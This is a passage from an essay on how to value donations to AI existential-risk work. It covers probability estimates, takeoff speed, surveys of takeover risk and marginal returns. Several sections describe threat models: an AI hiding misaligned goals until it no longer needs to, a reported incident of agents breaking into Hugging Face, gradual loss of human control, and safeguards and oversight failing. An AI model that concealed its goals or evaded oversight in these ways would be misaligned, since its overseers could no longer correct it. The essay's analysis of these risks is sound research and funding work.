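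Matthews also complained that people invented the probabilities. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a $1,000 donation to MIRI that lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ would be brilliant, but one that lowers it by a figure with dozens more zeroes after the decimal point would save practically nobody. He didn't believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was right.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calculated the smaller figure as 10⁻⁶⁶ and said that nobody should ever use such a number. For comparison, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building on which he lands, and a newspaper falls on his face, announcing that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. He also turns out to have won the lottery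 twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's smaller figure for the probability that a $1,000 gift helps to avert a catastrophe.

Alexander showed that people can't add zeroes freely until a calculation agrees with their intuition. But his argument works only for donors who count future people. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, $1,000 saves less than a ten-millionth of a life, even at the more generous figure of 10⁻¹⁷. To match malaria medicine, $1,000 has to lower the risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Salamon's estimate implies 10⁻⁶, and a sceptic might say 10⁻¹³. All three numbers are too small to judge by intuition, but none is ridiculous, and Alexander's tornado example doesn't help anyone choose between them, so Matthews's complaint still holds in that range.

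Alexander himself didn't fully follow the calculation. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential-risk charities, and admitted that he could justify the limit only as a way to stay sane.

### Averages and typical outcomes

A donor who accepts all the probabilities in a calculation can still misread the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of 12.5%. The eight possible combinations look quite different:

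| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The eight products still average 12.5%, but half of them are below 1% and only one is above 10%. A single low factor makes the product small, and a high factor elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100%.

Bates, a health economist, applied this idea to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he entered in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of six steps towards a catastrophe caused by AI that has escaped human control. The steps include whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether an unsafe system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%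 if somebody builds AI as capable as people. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, picking a random person's answer for each step. The median risk was just under 3% and the geometric mean was 1.6%, but about 5% of the runs gave a risk of 50% or more.

Bates preferred the 1.6% figure as a summary and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. A donor who multiplies the risk by the number of lives at stake needs the ordinary mean, which Bates reported was still close to the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. If a gift removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected value is about nine times as high at 15% as at 1.6%. Bates thought that most work worth funding before his analysis would still be worth funding.

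The method is also flawed because it combines one person's answer on the first step with another person's answer on the next, which treats pessimism about one step as unrelated to pessimism about the other. If pessimistic answers tend to go together, the simulations underestimate the average risk. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, their average answer was 23.2%.

The spread also affects the value of a gift, because the share of the risk that money removes may vary with the risk. A charity has little to prevent if the risk is low, and a little extra research may change nothing if catastrophe is nearly certain, so most of a donation's value might come from the cases in between. Bates wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which kind of world we live in, and suggested starting with whether people could contain an AI that misbehaved.

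### Gifts that might raise the risk

Unlike these corrections, Karnofsky's other argument could imply that a gift does more harm than good. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the charity and why withholding money would probably serve the charity's mission better than donating.

The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with what people want, and hoped either to build such a "Friendly" AI or to help others do so. Karnofsky thought this very dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the AI on, even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages, and here the first full test would put the whole world at risk.

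Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that a very capable tool would be much safer and could help people study the remaining dangers. He said the institute had hardly discussed this possibility, and that it might draw developers away from the safer course by encouraging work on agents.

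He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to the AI people eventually built, so he thought a gift would most likely have no effect. But if the institute's work did affect the risk of extinction, he expected it to increase that risk.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and it spent much of its time on activities only loosely related to its goal. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. For donors determined to support the cause, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account that would hold their money until a better organisation appeared.

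Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence. He said the other objections were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He and Yudkowsky disputed the argument about tools. Yudkowsky pointed out that a tool might recommend a DNA sequence and say it produces a protein that cures cancer, when no human could check the claim. Designing a tool that gives honest and understandable advice would raise many of the same problems as designing a safe agent, and would need the same specialists. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

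Muehlhauser was right about the incentives. By 2026 the leading companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools were the natural way for AI to develop. But the sale of these agents does not show that the institute's research made agents any safer, and a donor in 2012 had only the institute's arguments to rely on.

### Speeding up AI and making it respectable

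A gift can also do harm by funding work that succeeds. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI from human judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for the public. Research meant to make AI follow people's wishes also made it a better product, which brought in customers and investment. Safety research can also reassure governments and buyers, even if it solves only the problems of today's systems.

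Warnings can have a similar effect, since anyone who hears that AI may become the most powerful technology in history might decide to build it first. People worried about AI helped to create all three of the companies that later led the field:

- Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, and Thiel's investment fund became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn invested too.
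- OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board.
- Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's adjustment, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led its first round of investment.

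Most of this money was investment, though the $30 million for OpenAI was a charitable grant. The history is therefore better evidence about the effect of safety-minded people than about the effect of donations. All three companies employ safety researchers, and each has also given its rivals a reason to move faster.

Defenders of these decisions say that somebody else would have built powerful AI anyway, perhaps a little later and with less care. If so, the decisions would have given up a little time in exchange for more influence over how companies develop the technology. Critics answer that competition between the three companies is a main reason AI is being developed so quickly. Nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without those companies, so people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about whether the effect was good.

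### What a chance of harm does to the estimate

Suppose a $10 million programme has a 1% chance of lowering existential risk by ten percentage points. On average, it lowers the risk by 10 basis points, at a cost of $1 million per basis point. If it also has a 0.8% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the average reduction falls to 2 basis points and the cost of each rises to $5 million.

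That is still far below the break-even price of $3.2 billion. The chance of harm would have to reach about 0.9997% before malaria medicine did as much good. At 1% the programme would have no expected benefit, and above that it would be expected to do more harm than good. The possibility of harm therefore matters mostly because it might outweigh the benefit. If each of the two probabilities could be wrong by a quarter in either direction, the net chance of helping could be anywhere from −0.25% to 0.65%, so the donor can't be sure that the gift helps.

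This calculation should include only harms that the donor has some reason to expect. Nearly every action, including giving malaria medicine, has unknown effects on the distant future. If a donor has no idea whether such an effect will be good or bad, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value. The arguments about OpenAI and ChatGPT are different because they describe a particular way that safety work speeds up AI, and a donor can ask whether it applies to a given organisation. A group that publishes better training methods is more likely to speed up AI this way than one that tests finished systems for dangerous abilities, although a good test result may also help a company sell its product.

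Kaas accepted this objection in principle. Even if only one charity offered very large returns, he wrote, a donor would have to check that giving it more money wouldn't do harm. His case against the Bayesian adjustment doesn't help with that check, because a prior that allows for enormous benefits leaves just as much room for enormous harm.

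## Chances of survival under a fast and a slow takeoff

A donor who has estimated survival separately for fast and slow takeoffs can combine the two by weighting each by how likely it is. If *f* is the chance that the takeoff is fast, then

overall survival = *f* × (survival if fast) + (1 − *f*) × (survival if slow)

Suppose a takeoff has a 30% chance of being fast, and people have a 50% chance of surviving a fast takeoff and an 85% chance of surviving a slow one. The overall chance of survival is then 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 85%, or 74.5%. Both survival figures have to describe the same outcome over the same period. The cases also have to cover every possibility, so a donor who thinks AI may never get far beyond human ability needs a third case.

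The overall chance of survival isn't enough to work out the chances under fast and slow takeoffs. If one takeoff in five is fast, overall survival of 75% could come from 35% in fast takeoffs and 85% in slow ones, or from 95% in fast takeoffs and 70% in slow ones. Two donors who agree on the 75% could therefore disagree about which kind of takeoff is safer.

### Why a fast takeoff may lower survival

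In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, a safety researcher then at Berkeley, very roughly estimated a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about that risk. His main reason was that he expected a gradual takeoff, in which AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and researchers would find the cause and fix it. His argument implies a lower figure for a fast takeoff, because a fatal failure could come before anyone had learned from the small ones.

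In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Rodriguez spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. She asked him why OpenAI couldn't simply learn from each failure, such as the incident in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo answered that a clever AI with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers would not see the most dangerous errors in time. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at almost every mental task) to rethink their methods and repeat some of the training. He expected these delays to total more than a few months, and probably more than a year.

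Shah was less worried about hidden errors. He said he would be very surprised if an AI deceived people well enough to cause extinction without anyone having caught an earlier, less harmful attempt. His argument gives more reason for confidence if takeoff lasts ten years than if it lasts ten weeks.

A fast takeoff may also leave one project far ahead of the rest. An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy estimated that the leading AI model's median lead over the runner-up, measured by computing power, had been about nine months (0.74 years). With such a lead, a project that went from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in six months would finish before its nearest rival had started. If the takeoff lasted three years, several projects would go through it at the same time. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on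 AI 2027*, 2026) that in a fast takeoff there might be a moment when one company or government could take over the world if it wanted to, and that everything afterwards would depend on that choice.

But speed and concentration don't always go together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* treats them as separate variables, so its scenarios include rapid progress among many rivals and gradual progress under one dominant actor. A lead can also become more valuable during a slow takeoff. If AI makes research much faster but ideas spread between companies no faster than before, a one-year lead could be worth as much as a lead of decades is today.

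### Why a slow takeoff may be no safer

A slow takeoff gives more developers time to build dangerous systems and prolongs the competition between them. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance that all ten avoid one is only about 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to one developer over many years. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that safeguards and dangerous abilities will improve at uneven rates, so there will be periods when AI can do something that nobody yet knows how to control. If each period carries a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the total chance over 50 periods is 39%. The argument depends on the risk staying at around 1%. If getting through each period makes the next one safer, the total can remain small however long the takeoff lasts.

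People might not learn enough from the small failures that reassured Shah, either. A developer who trains away the visible misbehaviour could leave an AI that has learned to hide it, so there would be fewer warnings. Repeated accidents might also damage the institutions people need in order to agree on a response.

Shah himself described a catastrophe that requires no deception. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems that decide better than they do, until AI runs the whole economy and people have little say in it. They might not notice when they lost control. In an earlier survey, leading AI safety and governance researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave a 16% chance to one superintelligent system having abruptly taken over, and 34% to two scenarios in which society gradually comes to rely on systems with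 the wrong goals.

Kokotajlo favours a deliberate slowdown but pointed out another danger in it. Companies would keep building data centres while an agreement lasted. If it then collapsed, they would race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when it began, and the takeoff would be faster than it would have been without the agreement. He therefore wants any agreement to provide for destroying the new data centres if it breaks down.

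### Clean AI and messy AI

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, the forum post that recorded the four inputs from Anna Salamon's 2009 talk, was an early attempt to estimate the value of safety work separately for a fast and a slow takeoff. It describes two possible worlds. In the "clean" world, intelligence is a single quantity, like the number of neutrons in a reactor, and AI improves fast. In the "messy" world, intelligence depends on its surroundings, as fitness does in evolution, and AI improves slowly. The post assigns a 20% chance to the clean world, 60% to the messy one and 20% to everything else.

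| Step | Clean and fast | Messy and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity builds advanced AI before dying out some other way | 80% | 70% |
| Without safeguards, AI kills everyone | 80% | 80% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that current work saves humanity in this world | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance that we are in this world | 20% | 60% |
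| Product | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The author rounded the two chances to 7% and 3% before weighting them, which gave 1.4% and 1.8%. These figures measure the benefit of current work. The same inputs also give the chance that AI doesn't kill everyone, which is 61.6% in the clean world (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) and 60.8% in the messy world (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7). So the two worlds are almost equally dangerous, but current work does more than twice as much good in the clean one.

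The author's main point was that work that helps in one world can do harm in the other. The Singularity Institute seemed to favour clean AI and to discourage most other research. If AI turned out messy, this could leave fewer people able to make it safe, and a gift to the institute might increase expected deaths. On the post's numbers, the messy world is three times as likely as the clean one, so a loss of 2.6 percentage points in the messy world would cancel a gain of 7.7 points in the clean world. The author saw less danger in work on making messy AI safe, which would do no harm in a clean world as long as nobody ran reckless tests.

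One commenter saw no reason to suppress either kind of research, since the wrong kind would merely fail and might still supply useful ideas. Another thought extra work on clean AI would probably do more good because most academics already studied messy AI. But this commenter was counting everyone who built messy AI, while the author was worried about how few people were trying to make it safe.

By 2026 the leading AI systems were large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, so they were much closer to the messy description. But many researchers now expect these systems to improve very quickly once they can do AI research. The table has no column for AI that is both messy and fast, though that may be the case a donor most needs to consider.

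### Sorting catastrophes by speed

The 2023 contest entry that measured how far ahead the leading model was also contains a tree of scenarios. The entrants assumed that a catastrophe involving human-level AI had already occurred and asked what probably came before it. They gave a 60% chance that competition had been intense. They put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% under intense competition and 30% under mild competition. They also estimated how often one project would have led the field, and how often the AI would have been misaligned, with goals that conflicted with what people wanted.

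| Competition and takeoff | Share of catastrophes | One project leads | Misaligned, if one leads | Misaligned, if several lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Mild, fast | 12% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Mild, slow | 28% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The "intense, fast" row gives misaligned AI in 74% of catastrophes (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80%), and the "mild, fast" row gives 66%. Weighting the two rows by their shares gives an average of 72% for fast takeoffs. The same steps give 58% for slow takeoffs. The entrants gave only short reasons for these numbers and often said they were unsure.

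It would be easy to read 72% and 58% as chances of dying, or to subtract them from 100% and call the result survival. They are neither, because the tree leaves out every future in which nothing went wrong. To get the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff, a donor also needs to know how common catastrophes and fast takeoffs are. The entrants put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 26%, if people build human-level AI by 2070. Fast takeoffs account for 42% of the catastrophes in the tree, so

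chance of catastrophe if fast = 42% × 26% / *f*

| Chance of a fast takeoff (*f*) | Catastrophe if fast | Catastrophe if slow |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 19% |
| 42% | 26% | 26% |
| 60% | 18% | 38% |

The same tree can therefore make a fast takeoff much more or much less dangerous than a slow one, depending on a number that the tree doesn't include. Humanity would also recover from some of these catastrophes. The entrants estimated that existential catastrophes made up 11.7 percentage points of the 26%, and attributed about half of that to people losing control of AI.

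### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates come closer to what a donor needs, though they usually combine takeoff speed with the effort put into safety. Greenblatt (2025) described five situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government has one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has little support and limited computing power. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

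If we count every future without a takeover as survival, the chance of survival is 93% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E. The 68-point gap can't all be due to speed, because people in Plan A have both more time and more determination to use it. A slow takeoff in which nobody did any safety work might be nearly as dangerous as Plan E.

Kokotajlo's estimates have the same limitation. *AI 2040*, a scenario by his group, the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. He thought such a deal would still leave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Under current conditions, he said, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. That suggests the chance of survival is about 85% with the delay and below 50% without it. His group gave something like the deal only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

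Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), warned about rapid self-improvement when he joined the company's board in September 2026, but gave no probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expected people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". In his view, speed matters mainly because it limits how much alignment work gets done before superintelligence is built.

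An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all people, on average. Permanently losing control would still be an existential catastrophe. But on Greenblatt's guess, removing a basis point of takeover risk saves about 400,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, rather than the 800,000 it would save if a takeover killed everyone, so the cost per life saved doubles.

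The largest recent set of estimates comes from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, the organisers asked them for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without distinguishing between fast and slow takeoffs. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 14% and a quarter were at or above 50%, with extremes of 5% and 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and some respondents said that disempowerment need not be a disaster.

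The organisers had invited leaders in existential-risk work, most of whom presumably chose it because they thought the risk was high. One critic said the guests came mainly from a few closely connected groups and represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Forecasters with strong records on other questions have given much lower figures. A donor can use the survey to see what people in the field believe, but it is weak evidence that the risk is 25%.

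Survey respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence about takeoff speed. According to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

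### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by listing four ways people might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If neither happens, extremely powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would try to destroy us (oversight).

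Catastrophe requires all four to fail. The method takes the chance that each one works if those before it have failed, subtracts each from 100%, and multiplies the results:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
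| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). These risks cover the next few thousand years and include a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

The philosophers conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be extremely confident in at least some of the stories. But the estimated risk also depends on the number of stories. Someone who gave each story a 50% chance would get a risk of 6.25% with four stories and 0.4% with eight. People often choose something near 50% when they know little, so a longer list can lower the estimate without adding any knowledge.

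Once a takeoff has run its course, both kinds of plateau have failed and only alignment and oversight remain, so a donor can't use these totals directly in the takeoff formula. The moderate optimist's risk is then 25% rather than 6.25%, and the pessimist's is 81%. The speed of the takeoff can also affect whether alignment and oversight succeed. If, for example, a slow takeoff gives each a 50% chance and a fast one lowers those chances to 30% and 20%, the risk rises from 25% in the slow takeoff to 56% in the fast one.

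Each story also calls for different work, and some of that work conflicts. In one example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. A donor who expects a fast takeoff has less reason to fund this preparation, because people would have little time to agree on a ban.

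### How fast the takeoff might be

The case for a fast takeoff rests on AI doing AI research. Suppose that better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling is harder because the easy improvements have already been made. If it takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes six months and this pattern continues, the doublings keep getting faster until progress hits some physical limit, within two years of the start. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, progress slows down.

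Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A rough comparison in the same paper gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

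Lifland starts his estimate earlier, with AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. His median time from that point to superintelligence is two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. A two-year takeoff would be slow or moderate by older definitions, but many people who warn about a "fast takeoff" today mean something like this.

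Subtracting Lifland's median date for automated coding (2032) from his median date for superintelligence (about 2036) gives about four years, which is longer than the typical gap of two years. Both stages have a small chance of taking a very long time, and when he adds them together, those long delays push the median date for superintelligence further back.

Other forecasts from the same group are about timelines. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the expected date of automated coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group later reported slightly shorter timelines again. None of these changes shows that the takeoff itself will be faster.

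Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI judges estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The trend is consistent with the first stage of the feedback, in which AI speeds up the people who build it. But the speed of the takeoff also depends on whether improvements are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them, which the trend doesn't show.

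A donor could defend putting the chance of a fast takeoff between 20% and 60%, depending partly on what counts as fast. If the chance of survival is 50% in a fast takeoff and 85% in a slow one, the overall chance of survival falls from 78% to 64% over that range. A donor who changes the definition of fast also has to change the survival figures, because takeoffs that last a year or two then move from one group to the other.

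### Where extra work raises survival most

A donor could not work out where money helps from a survival estimate alone, even a reliable one. Let *p* be the chance of survival. The odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a piece of research adds a small fixed amount, *d*, to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before, and it can never raise the chance of survival above 100%.

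The slope of the log-odds is 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Turning this around gives the effect on survival:

gain in survival ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

The gain is greatest when the chance of survival is 50%, and is the same at 20% as at 80%. In the earlier examples, a gift instead removes a fixed share of the risk. The two assumptions give the most different results when survival is unlikely. The table gives the gain in basis points.

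| Chance of survival | Gain if work adds 0.01 to the log-odds | Gain if work removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 95 |
| 20% | 16 | 80 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 |

Log-odds make more sense if a doomed world has many problems, so that fixing one rarely saves anyone. A fixed share makes more sense if the work prevents a certain proportion of fatal accidents and nothing else would have gone wrong. Nobody has the data to show which is closer to the truth. The choice matters little if a donor thinks survival is 95% likely, but it changes the estimated value of a donation by a factor of 20 if they think survival is 5% likely.

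The donor should work out the gain for each kind of takeoff and then average the two, weighted by probability. In the example at the start of this section, fast takeoffs contribute 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 and slow ones 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.089, so the total gain is 0.164 × *d*. Using the overall survival of 74.5% instead gives 0.190 × *d*, which is 16% too high. Using the mean answer also overstates the gain when experts disagree. If each answer in the summit survey is equally likely to be right, the survey's mean and standard deviation (24 percentage points) give an average gain of 0.166 × *d*, compared with 0.225 × *d* at the mean answer.

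A gift can also improve the chance of survival by making a slow takeoff more likely, for instance by supporting an agreement between governments. The benefit then depends on the difference between the two survival rates. If the chance of survival is 50% in a fast takeoff and 85% in a slow one, moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance by 0.35 percentage points, or 35 basis points. If the two rates are equal, the shift doesn't change the chance of survival, however high the risk is.

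If research comes too late to help in a fast takeoff, *d* is zero there and the gain in the example falls from 0.164 × *d* to 0.089 × *d*. Lifland nevertheless thought slower takeoffs were less pressing, because people could still act on them later. Greenblatt advised concentrating on Plans C and D, in which a company has a few months to spare or a small team has a little computing power. Those plans are riskier than Plan A, but unlike Plan E, they include someone ready to use the research.

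## How much risk an extra dollar removes

A new gift adds to the work the field already does, so its effect depends on how much others have spent. Suppose 500 researchers would have a 9% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance. The average contribution across all 1,000 is 0.01 percentage points each, but the second 500 add only one point between them, or 0.002 points each. A donor who uses the average to estimate the effect of funding one more researcher therefore overstates it at least fivefold.

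### Logarithmic returns

A common assumption is that each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. Let *S* be the field's annual spending, *S*₀ the level at which its work starts to have any effect, and *k* the number of basis points that each doubling removes. Then

basis points removed = *k* × log₂(*S* / *S*₀)

The slope of this curve gives the price of the next basis point:

price = *S* × ln 2 / *k* ≈ 0.69 × *S* / *k*

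Suppose each doubling removes one percentage point, so *k* is 100, and the work starts to have an effect at $1 million a year.

| Annual spending | Basis points removed | Average price | Price of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 332 | $30,000 | $69,000 |
| $100 million | 664 | $150,000 | $690,000 |
| $500 million | 897 | $560,000 | $3.5 million |
| $2 billion | 1,097 | $1.8 million | $14 million |
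| $10 billion | 1,329 | $7.5 million | $69 million |

At $500 million a year, removing the next basis point of risk costs about six times the average cost per basis point. The average depends on the guess about where the work starts to have an effect, but the cost of the next basis point doesn't.

These prices assume that one year's spending produces the whole effect. If the field has to spend at the higher level for ten years, the donor has to give $3.5 million every year, and removing a basis point of risk costs $35 million. Some models avoid this ambiguity by counting doublings of all the work ever done.

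The price of removing a basis point of risk also rises as the field grows. According to a September 2025 analysis that Hazem cites, about 1,100 people were working on AI safety, and the technical side was growing by about 21% a year. If spending grows at that rate and returns are logarithmic, the price doubles in less than four years, so a 2021 estimate would be far too low for a gift in 2026.

Nobody has measured *k*. Hazem assumes each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, based on a commenter's suggestion of 5% to 10%. A 5% cut is one percentage point if the risk is 20%, as in the table, but only a tenth of a point if the risk is 2%, which makes every price in the last column ten times higher.

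Returns needn't be logarithmic. A research programme may achieve little until it has enough engineers, computing power and experienced supervisors to run large experiments. The hires who complete that team would add more than the first ones. The effect of an extra dollar also depends on which researchers it funds. Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities which implies that the less productive half of researchers produce about 15% of the work.

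### Ways to estimate the effect

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) reviewed ten ways to judge a grant's cost-effectiveness and ruled out randomised trials, because there is only one world in which to test whether humanity survives. He wrote the piece a few years earlier for the charity adviser SoGive and published it on the forum in July 2026 as "very old work".

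Some methods count the same benefit twice. If a project needs both a donor and a researcher willing to take a pay cut, each can truthfully say it wouldn't have happened without them. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. In this case, each gets half. Nobody can calculate Shapley values for a whole field, but Sempere suggests roughly approximating them by lowering the estimate in proportion to the number of people a project needs.

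One approach is to estimate the chance that a single project succeeds at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 million project has a 30% chance of producing a useful safety technique. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the leading companies adopt the technique, and a 5% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. If all three happen, existential risk falls by 20 basis points. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.03 basis points, which works out to about $67 million per basis point. If the 5% should have been 50%, the cost is about $6.7 million per basis point.

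Sempere prefers to estimate what the whole field has achieved and then divide by its size, because the chance that one researcher prevents a catastrophe is too small to picture. Donors who start from a single project can still check their estimate against the whole field. If the field spent $500 million a year and reduced risk at a cost of $6.7 million per basis point, it would remove about 75 basis points a year, or 7.5 percentage points in ten years, which is impossible if the total risk is only 5%.

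Evaluators can also count intermediate results, such as papers or trained researchers. A fellowship could compare the later careers of applicants who barely got in with those of applicants who barely missed, which would be close to an experiment. Few groups publish evaluations of any kind. In the comments on Trazzi's question about an AI safety GiveWell, someone from the funding platform Manifund cited only one of its own evaluations, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and said no others were planned.

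The most detailed model of this type is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), which measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI resist inputs designed to fool it). A professor's hour counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's hour counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

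| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One talented scientist studying trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student studying trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

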